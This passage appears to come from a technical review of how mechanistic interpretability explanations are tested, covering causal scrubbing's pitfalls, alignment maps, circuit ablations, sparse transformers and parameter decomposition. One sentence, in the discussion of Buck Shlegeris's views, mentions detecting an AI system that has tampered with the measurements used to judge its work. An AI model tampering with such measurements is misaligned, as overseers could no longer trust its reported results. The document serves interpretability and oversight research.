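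An explanation can also name the wrong feature. Causal scrubbing can't separate features that always agree in the dataset, like "even" and "above 100" in the parity example, and near agreement is almost as bad. Suppose features A and B are each true half the time and disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, evenly in both directions. The network always outputs A, which is the correct label, but the hypothesis names B. A swap that preserves B will change A with probability 2ε(1 − ε), while shuffling the labels produces an error half the time, so

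loss recovered = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)/0.5 = (1 − 2ε)².

If features A and B disagree on 5% of inputs, the false hypothesis recovers 81% of the loss. If they disagree on 1%, it recovers 96%, and a researcher would probably conclude that the explanation was right apart from some minor pathway. The remedy is to test on inputs where A and B disagree, which the researcher has to make if the dataset has few or none.

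Finally, tests that check only the output accept mechanisms that never affect it, and local checks can miss them too. Suppose one unit of the parity network detects multiples of 3 but has no outgoing connections. An explanation that gives this unit a role in recording multiples of 3, and then ignores the result, will also pass the local checks because the unit does carry that information. A researcher can detect the unused mechanism by removing each part of the explanation in turn and checking whether the score changes. However, redundant parts will also appear unused if the network needs only one of them.

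### Errors that cancel

All these explanations at least match or nearly match the network's outputs. Cancellation is a more serious failure, in which helpful and harmful swaps offset each other in the average.

Suppose the inputs are pairs of bits, all four equally common, and the label is 1 if the bits differ (the XOR function). The network ignores the second bit and outputs the first. The hypothesis is that it ignores the first bit and outputs the second, so scrubbing preserves the second bit and redraws the first, which makes the network's output 0 or 1 with equal probability.

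| Input | Label | Network's answer | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages match exactly, although the hypothesis is wrong about which bit the network uses. This example is a slightly unfair criticism of the test because the network performs no better than chance. The loss after shuffling the labels is also 0.5, so there is no loss to recover and the usual percentage is undefined.

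Cancellation can also happen in a network that performs well above chance. Suppose the input is a list of digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the label is the sum of the whole list. The network computes the sum correctly but then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. According to the hypothesis, the last number doesn't matter. When scrubbing redraws it, there are three possible results:

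- In a quarter of runs, −1 replaces +1. This lowers the network's answer by 2 and corrects its mistake, so the error is 0.
- In another quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error grows to 4.
- In the other half, the new number is the same as the old one, and the error stays at 2.

The average is still 2, compared with 6.0 after shuffling the labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Using squared error would have exposed the problem here, because the average would rise from 4 to 6, but it would not help in the XOR case, where every error is 0 or 1 and squaring changes nothing.

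Both examples depend on the network making mistakes. If its loss is already as low as possible, no swap can improve some answers to offset the ones that get worse. Cancellation is therefore a bigger worry on tasks the network does badly.

A better fix is to compare the results for each input separately. In the XOR example, scrubbing changes the expected error by 0.5 on every input. In the other example, the average error falls to 1 for lists ending in +1 and rises to 3 for lists ending in −1.

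However, effects can also cancel within a single input. The discussion below Redwood Research's appendix gives the example of a network that computes

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

with three separate components. An explanation that mentions only one of the positive components predicts the output perfectly but leaves out two thirds of the mechanism. With causal scrubbing's default settings, both omitted components receive the same random input x′ and contribute sin(x′) − sin(x′) = 0, so the output never changes. Drawing a different input for each would expose the omission, because the two contributions would no longer cancel.

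Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation should match every output or only the average. Those who favour averages argue that an explanation shouldn't have to cover noise. But something with no net effect on this dataset may have a large effect on another. For example, a leftover memorised circuit might add harmless noise here and ruin the network's answers elsewhere. The better choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is to predict how the network will behave on new data, comparing individual outputs is safer, even though it will make most explanations look worse.

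### False explanations that improve the score

Redwood Research constructed a game in which a false explanation makes the network look much better than it is. The input is a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, with the modes equally common. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network can't compute. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", for the following scores:

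| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A guess is right half the time, so guessing scores an average of 0.5 in EASY mode and −5 in HARD mode. The network uses the best strategy, which is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode. Its average score is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

According to the false hypothesis, the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Suppose scrubbing starts from a HARD input whose correct answer is 1. Scrubbing can replace it with any input for which the hypothesis predicts an output of 1. Half of these are other HARD inputs, on which the network outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the network guesses 1. That answer is correct for the original input, so it scores 10. The average score for HARD inputs is therefore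 5.

The average score for EASY inputs drops slightly, from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of their replacements are HARD inputs, which score 0, and the others repeat the original guess, which still earns 0.5 on average. The overall score is then (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the real score.

The network hasn't learned to compute the hash. The hypothesis includes the correct answer, and scrubbing uses the hypothesis to choose the samples, so the choice of samples leaks the answer. A researcher who requires the averages to match would notice the gap between 2.625 and 0.25. But if the explanation also left out something worth 2.375 points, that fault would cancel the surplus and the averages would match exactly. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by comparing the outputs directly. On HARD inputs the explanation outputs a bit and the network outputs "I don't know", so the explanation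 fails before any swaps.

Scrubbing can also improve a score by reducing noise. When a network stores two features in one neuron, each interferes with the other, which adds an error with some variance σ². If scrubbing takes this error from another input, its variance is still σ², and the average loss comes out about right. But a researcher could also rewrite the error as two equal halves and draw each from a different input. The variance would then be

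(σ/2)² + (σ/2)² = σ²/2,

because the halves no longer rise and fall together. The scrubbed network suffers half as much from the interference as the real one. Drawing the two halves from the same input fixes this, but in a real network it may not be obvious which terms belong together.

A more natural case is a network that uses a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong, and a second circuit that suppresses it. On inputs where the rule is right, the suppression only does harm. Suppose that on such an input the rule raises the correct answer's logit by 3, the suppression lowers it by 1, and some unknown mechanism raises it by 1. The total is 3. An explanation that includes only the rule also predicts 3, so it seems complete despite missing two mechanisms. Redwood Research points to heads in GPT-2 small that work against the correct name in the task about Mary and John as a real example of such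 suppression.

### An adversary who adds detail

In each of these cases, the hypothesis leaves out something that would change the score. Redwood Research therefore proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to change its score as much as possible. If no addition makes much difference, the hypothesis probably includes everything that matters. Redwood credits much of the idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

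The adversary writes a second hypothesis and joins it to the original. The joined hypothesis permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it, so each swap must preserve two values at a node instead of one. In the hash game, the adversary can add that the mode matters. HARD inputs can then replace only HARD inputs, and the average falls from 2.625 to its true value of 0.25.

In the XOR example, adding the claim that the first bit matters doesn't help the adversary, because scrubbing then preserves both bits and the average error stays at 0.5. The adversary can instead add that the first bit matters only when the second bit is 1. Scrubbing then leaves 01 and 11 unchanged, and the network gets both wrong. The other two inputs still have an average error of 0.5, so the overall average rises to 0.75, which reveals the cancellation.

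No such addition works for the list ending in +1 or −1. The new last number has the same average within each group as the one it replaces, however finely the adversary divides the inputs. The network's answer is also never too low, so the average error remains exactly 2.

Instead of drawing a swap at random, the adversary can choose the worst one the hypothesis permits, which here means always using +1 as the last number. The error is then 2 for lists that already end in +1 and 4 for the others, and the average of 3 exposes the false hypothesis. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong an explanation is, because one unusual input can produce the same bad result for an explanation with a small gap as for one that is wrong throughout.

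Joining hypotheses also has an unsolved problem. The adversary should be as free as the researcher to rewrite the network's graph, but the new graph may have a completely different shape from the original, leaving no way to combine the two. Redwood Research call this "a pretty bad problem" because such rewrites seem very important in practice. When they wrote in 2022, ARC had worked on it for some time without solving it. Redwood Research also expect that people will usually be unable to understand explanations detailed enough to survive an adversary.

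They doubt that any procedure can reject every false explanation in the way that a proof checker such as Lean rejects every mathematical proof with an invalid step. They conjecture, without a proof, that no efficient algorithm can do this and that the problem is probably NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. They argue that ignoring a correlation can make a network look better as well as worse, so a good score never rules out that the explanation omits a correlation no one has pointed out yet.

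### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many different explanations pass for the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned XOR, and they looked for explanations in the form of logic gates.

Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each, where an interpretation is a way to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons. Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR and found 159 places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect accuracy, with at least one for each algorithm. Most of these explanations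 contradict one another because they name different gates or put the same gate in different places.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a general reason for the disagreement about where the variables are. Even if a network and an explanation respond identically to every matching intervention, their responses don't determine which part of the network corresponds to each variable. Locating the variables also requires assigning them to parts of the network, and many assignments worked in the XOR network.

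When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

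They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they question whether having one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

These counts don't apply directly to causal scrubbing. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit by deleting the rest of the network, whereas scrubbing keeps the rest running on other inputs. Scrubbing would probably reject some of the 85 circuits, but it might still leave more than one, because a network that computes something twice may not have a single correct circuit.

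It is also debatable whether having many explanations is a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Any of the 45,543 interpretations might be good enough if a researcher only wants to predict or control a network on familiar inputs, but having so many contradictory interpretations pass is a serious problem for a researcher trying to find out whether the network computes a particular thing at a particular place.

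### Maps that can fit anything

The number of passing explanations also depends on how freely a researcher can translate between the network and the explanation. The alignment map, which converts activations to new coordinates for an interchange intervention, is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, *any* algorithm for a task passes on *any* network that performs the task. The proof needs some further assumptions:

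- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.

These conditions are enough because they let a sufficiently complicated map do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. If every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. If every output can be produced by some activation, the map can also select one that produces the algorithm's answer after a swap.

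*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to an older debate in philosophy. On a loose enough definition, almost anything counts as implementing any computation. The theorem shows that stricter requirements, such as requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions, can fail to solve this problem if the translation is flexible enough, although philosophers had assumed they would solve it.

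Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. In one experiment, language models from the Pythia family had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. It was also high for two small trained models that never learned the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors match, the most complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network. But accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector, probably because the map was too small to isolate that vector.

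It helps to test the map on new material. When the training and test sentences used different names, accuracy on the name task was low, so the map had partly memorised its training examples. It also helps to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's own performance during training, as expected if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But there is good evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly, and a linear test may reject a true explanation of those features. Sutter and colleagues have no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

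*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find features that the network doesn't use. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". An added neuron records whether the subject is male (−1) or female (+1), but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are".

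If each activation is a pair (gender, number), a sentence about one man might be (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about one woman (1, −0.5). Both produce "is". A researcher who swaps only along the diagonal between the two directions, using the man's sentence as the base and the woman's as the source, adds 1 to both coordinates of the base and gets (0, 0.5), which produces "are". The verb changes because the diagonal combines gender with number, which the model keeps separate, but the swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

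The same effect occurs in real models. Two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B is the more worrying example, because researchers had seriously proposed the explanation being tested, that the model represents whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. If so, replacing the "carry" from 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations alone didn't reveal such a variable. A slightly more flexible map, which follows the rotation with a linear transformation of just two dimensions, produced one that controlled the answer as predicted.

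But deleting those two dimensions barely affected the model's accuracy, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. A map of the same kind could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the map supplied the connection between carrying and tens.

Restricting the maps to rotations wouldn't rule this out, since a similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Deleting the supposed feature is a useful check but isn't decisive, because other parts of a model can compensate. The researchers also plotted how the output changed as they moved activations around the two dimensions. For a feature that the model uses, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each input's activations already lay in the region that produces that input's output. For the parasitic features, the direction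 that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

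## Swapping activations in trained networks

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on two trained transformers. The researchers had worked out an explanation of one by hand and started from a well-known account of the other. Both explanations scored well below 100% once they made specific claims.

### The parenthesis checker

One of the networks reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and decides whether it balances, as (()) does and)( doesn't. It has three layers with two attention heads each. On the test data it is right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. According to the explanation, it runs two checks:

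- *Count check.* The string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and it starts with an opening one.
- *Horizon check.* Counting from the right-hand end, the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones.

A head in the first layer computes, for each position, the proportion of parentheses from there to the end that are opening ones. MLPs turn these proportions into a pass or a fail. Two later heads carry the count result to the output, and another carries the horizon result.

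| What the explanation specifies | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads carry each result | 93% | 91% |
| That, and how the network does the count check | 88% | 87% |
| That, and how it does the horizon check | 84% | 88% |
| All three | 72% | 82% |

A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so one would expect these scores to fall if the explanation is roughly right but imprecise. The errors also accumulate. The scrubbed loss for the full explanation was 1.22, about the sum of the losses for the two partly detailed versions.

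An explanation with the wrong feature scored nearly as well as the corrected one. In an earlier version of the explanation, the count check compared only the two totals and ignored whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. That version recovered 88%, compared with 93% after the correction. The researchers already knew about the error from plotting the heads' outputs, and they noted that they would not have found it from the score alone.

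A control experiment makes the 88% score for the detailed count check less impressive too. The researchers gave the two later heads the first-layer head's output on a random string, which removes the proportion that head supposedly supplies. The score fell only to 84%.

The horizon check was harder to explain. The first explanation recovered 77%, and a revised one recovered 84% by allowing for the first-layer head attending somewhat to earlier positions as well as later ones. Scrubbing is especially strict here because it draws a separate input for each position. The head that carries the result responds to a failure at any position, so if just one position out of 40 appears to fail, the network can output "unbalanced".

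Adding claims about how the MLPs produce the horizon result raised the score of the 77% version to 84%, although the added claims permitted more swaps, which should have lowered it. The researchers concluded that the improvement was unjustified and came from breaking up correlations between the swapped inputs. So the false improvements seen in hand-built graphs also occur in trained networks.

The 72% looks worse still beside a simple guess. About 26% of the strings balance. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

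−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57,

which is 87% on the same scale. The full explanation therefore scores lower than a constant. But the scrubbed network has not lost all its information about the strings, because its accuracy is 82% and always answering "unbalanced" would give 74%. Its loss is high because the network is very confident, so when a swap misleads it, it is confidently wrong.

### Induction heads

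The other network is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of induction in this model, using web text that ends in tokens after which induction tends to help predict the next token.

An attention head forms a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position, which determines where it attends. It then copies a value from there. In the simple account of induction, the query is the current token, the key comes from a first-layer head that copies the previous token, and the value is the token to predict. This account implies that nothing else reaching the induction heads should matter.

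These scores use a different scale from the one for parentheses, so they are not directly comparable with the 72% above. The intact model has a loss of 0.160. Replacing the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs from a different text raises the loss to 0.213, which counts as 0%. Each score is the share of this 0.053 gap that an explanation recovers. The procedure is also simpler than full scrubbing, since it draws all the replacement activations for a given example from one other text.

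| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also include the last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
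| 4. Account 2, with three heads simplified in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Testing one input at a time would have made the simple explanation look much better than it is. Scrubbing only the values, for example, would have given a result of 90%.

Each revision restores information that was scrubbed away under the previous explanation. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, which changes its representation in a regular way, and the induction heads have probably adapted to this change. The induction heads also seem to match on more than one token, so a repeated "D-urs" is a stronger cue than a repeated "urs" when the model is completing "Dursley".

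The third revision deals with heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. The copies' positions vary between texts, so swapping in an attention pattern from another text does a lot of damage. Leaving the heads alone recovers 91% but explains little about them. In the fourth revision, the researchers treated three of the heads as if they attended only to the current token, and took the remaining error from the other text. They preferred this account, despite its lower score of 86%, because it is more specific.

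The low score for the simple account was not a great surprise. When the researchers described the experiment to some people who had written about induction heads, those people guessed the result roughly correctly. They evidently already saw the simple account as a simplification, though the degree of simplification had not been quantified.

### What a score such as 72% means

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers at Redwood Research, wrote a few months later that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but with lower scores he could not tell whether the explanations were good enough for work on AI alignment or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

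He proposed judging explanations by how well they help researchers with downstream tasks, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail or telling which of two mechanisms the network is using. Researchers could still search for explanations with high scrubbing scores, much as developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by the quality of their answers.

In a later review, Shlegeris was more pessimistic. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, or would, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed important to him. He wished Redwood had never worked on interpretability, and credited causal scrubbing with helping to persuade it to stop. For methods that use a model's internals, he suggested practical tests such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements used to judge its work.

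He also said that few people had adopted the method because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which gives researchers little incentive to get it working.

Lawrence Chan, another developer, replied below Redwood Research's post that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on many tiny models. He had written his own version to check published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), and those explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. Chan agreed that consistently poor scores were one reason for the method's limited use.

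The two disagree more about whether the method is still worth using than about the results. In the parenthesis checker, a constant guess scored better than the full explanation, which supports Shlegeris's doubts about the percentages. However, the scores were useful for comparing explanations of the same behaviour, and the induction study used them to find what the simple account had left out. Downstream tasks are also a limited test, because an explanation can be good enough for one task and wrong about everything the task doesn't involve.

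A comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggests treating scrubbing as a way to compute a hypothesis's prediction. On this reading, the full parenthesis explanation predicts a loss of 1.22 for a network whose real loss is 0.0003. The prediction is wrong, but we can't tell from the size of the error what fraction of the mechanism the explanation gets right.

### The circuit for choosing a name

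The most studied circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI), the task about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described it in *Interpretability in the wild* (2022). In outline, some attention heads detect that one name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

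They tested the circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how strongly the model still preferred the right name:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect).

M is a name's logit in the full model and F is its logit after the ablation. The ablation replaced the activation of each attention head outside the circuit with its mean over prompts containing three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts have no right answer because no name is repeated. The circuit scored 87%.

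Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ignore which word positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

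The original circuit specifies connections at particular word positions, so the test that best matches it ablates connections and distinguishes between positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the parts it leaves out must, on balance, reduce the model's tendency to choose that name.

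The order of averaging and dividing matters because the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names varies across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%, while averaging the percentages gives (75% + 150%)/2 = 112.5%.

Scores varied widely across prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's outputs for the two names are nearly equal and the denominator is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. This is a milder version of the cancellation found in constructed cases.

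Comparisons between published circuits are also unreliable. Miller and colleagues tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two studies used the same method. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, if the test uses zero ablation, a circuit needs to include the mechanism that makes the model predict that a name comes next, but it doesn't need to if the test uses the mean over name prompts.

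Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. A connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and resampling doesn't, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these transformers because an earlier study had compared their resampling results with the circuit for zero ablation. After Miller and colleagues matched the ablations, all three methods recovered the circuit without errors.

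So a score of 87% can mean something definite, but only together with the ablation, the comparison prompts and the way of averaging.

### Looking for the worst input

Reporting the worst results can keep good and bad ones from averaging out. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits. For each task, they took 1,000 normal inputs and 1,000 inputs to supply replacement activations, which gave a million pairs. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, which is zero when the two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

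For every circuit, the worst result was far from the mean. The researchers also took the ten worst pairs for each circuit and compared the circuit's three most likely outputs with the model's. They concluded that some components outside the circuit matter a great deal to the task, perhaps only on certain inputs. An average over many prompts can easily hide such components.

The search was fairly weak because it took the worst of a random sample rather than trying to construct a bad input, so the true worst case may be worse. As with an adversary who picks the worst permitted swap, a bad maximum doesn't show how often the circuit fails. The higher percentiles, which the study also reports, are more informative about that.

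### Swaps that create unnatural activations

All these tests assume that the network processes swapped activations the same way it processes natural ones. Grant and colleagues checked how far the activations produced by three common interventions depart from natural ones. The interventions were adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search.

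They measured each departure with the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This was true even when the intervention changed the model's behaviour as intended, so that success is poor evidence that the altered activations were natural. But the distance doesn't distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones.

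*Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an earlier example of a harmful departure, the subspace patching illusion. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records which of two names came first, as −1 or 1, but no later layer uses it. Another coordinate is always 0 on natural inputs, though a later layer would respond to a change in it. Every natural activation is then (−1, 0) or (1, 0).

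A researcher takes (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swaps only along the diagonal between the two coordinates. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and the part of it that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 1). The dormant coordinate is now active and the output changes, so the diagonal appears to carry information about the names that the network uses. In fact the network never uses the first coordinate, and never varies the second. (In the parasite features described earlier, the second direction was one that the model normally did use.)

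According to Liu and Chen, Wu and colleagues replied with an argument about how often such cases arise in practice. That frequency is hard to measure, because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Swapping a whole activation at one point avoids this illusion, because the inserted value is one the network computed.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

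Training a network that is simple to explain may be easier than explaining an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

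They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could achieve a loss of 0.15 with everything else fixed at its mean over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Performance fell sharply when they deleted the circuit and kept everything else.

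The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit passed the kind of downstream test that Shlegeris had recommended. The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. According to the explanation, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If so, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model treat a flat list as nested, while a very long list should dilute the signal and make it treat a nested list as flat. Both changes caused the predicted errors in the complete model, and longer lists also caused them in ordinary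 transformers of similar ability.

Even so, Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". They tested whether activations with the same meaning are interchangeable by restricting each node to two values, such as "in a string" and "not in a string". The circuits kept working on some tasks but not on others. Some nodes may fail because they represent something with more than two values, such as nesting depth. In early experiments, resampling the nodes outside the circuit was also a much harder test than mean ablation.

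They argue that using the mean does little harm, because an unnatural mean matters only if the circuit depends on the replaced nodes, and then it should usually lower performance, not raise it. They add that deleting the circuit as a further check reduces the chance of missing a dependence on normal variation. But that check would not catch the error in the earlier example of a network trained with dropout, where mean ablation made M2 look irrelevant because M3 took over. Deleting the supposed circuit, M1 and M3, would also damage that network, so the false explanation would pass both tests.

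Mean ablation has one advantage over swapping activations between paired prompts. In a task about the type of a variable, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping between them never disturbs the part of the network that copies the name. Replacing activations with their mean over all the training data removes information about the name, so the circuit has to include the copying mechanism to pass the test.

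Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so developers are unlikely to build frontier systems this way. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations. Early results show that changing a feature in the sparse model can produce the corresponding change in the ordinary one.

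### Making the ablations part of the search

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations, and uses ablations to decide where the divisions go. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. A separate small network estimates each piece's importance on the current input as a number g between 0 and 1.

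The test then multiplies each piece by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1, so a piece with g = 1 must stay as it is, while one with g = 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. The network's output should stay about the same for *every* permitted combination of masks. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to achieve this while marking as few pieces as possible as important.

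Requiring every combination to work is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Two pieces that cancel, like the two omitted sine terms in the earlier example, can be removed together without changing the output. But removing only one exposes the effect of the other, so both have to count as important.

The stricter rule also excludes explanations that are just lookup tables. A researcher could invent a separate piece for each input that gives the right output there and is supposedly irrelevant to every other input. Running these pieces one at a time would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly without revealing anything about how it works. Under the stricter rule, unimportant pieces can be present in any combination, so the invented pieces would interfere with each other.

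There are too many combinations to run them all, so the methods test a sample, which they choose in different ways. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) draws masks at random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026) also searches for the masks that cause the most error, adjusting them step by step to increase it.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Under random masks the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. The adversarial results depend on how long the attack runs:

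| Steps of the attack | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, so the longer attacks make the model's predictions far worse than uniform ones. Random ablations alone would not have revealed this. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, so it is unclear how many steps a good decomposition should withstand.

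The choice of masks also changed what a circuit looked like. For the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. Pruning the network using only the estimated importances gave a circuit of 14 pieces that could make this prediction. This circuit failed completely under adversarial masks, and pruning against those masks gave a much larger one. The small circuit still included some of the main pathways, and removing two of its pieces from the full model cut the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046.

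As a downstream task, the team also tried to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, with an "o". They found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output by hand. Standard fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects than the hand edit. Fine-tuning on only ten examples did better than the hand edit on nearby text, but worse across the whole dataset. The team describes the example as cherry-picked, because they chose a task that seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it.

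## Activations built from hypothesised features

When researchers build activations instead of swapping them, they add together features that usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They then test whether the network responds to a new combination of these features as it does to its own activations.

### The idea behind sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum of directions,

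x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the z's are zero on any one input.

An SAE is a small network that learns to write activations in this form. Its encoder computes the strengths z from x, and its decoder multiplies them by the learned directions to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

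‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the SAE for using many directions at once. A latent is a learned direction together with its strength. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 64 latents per dimension as typical.

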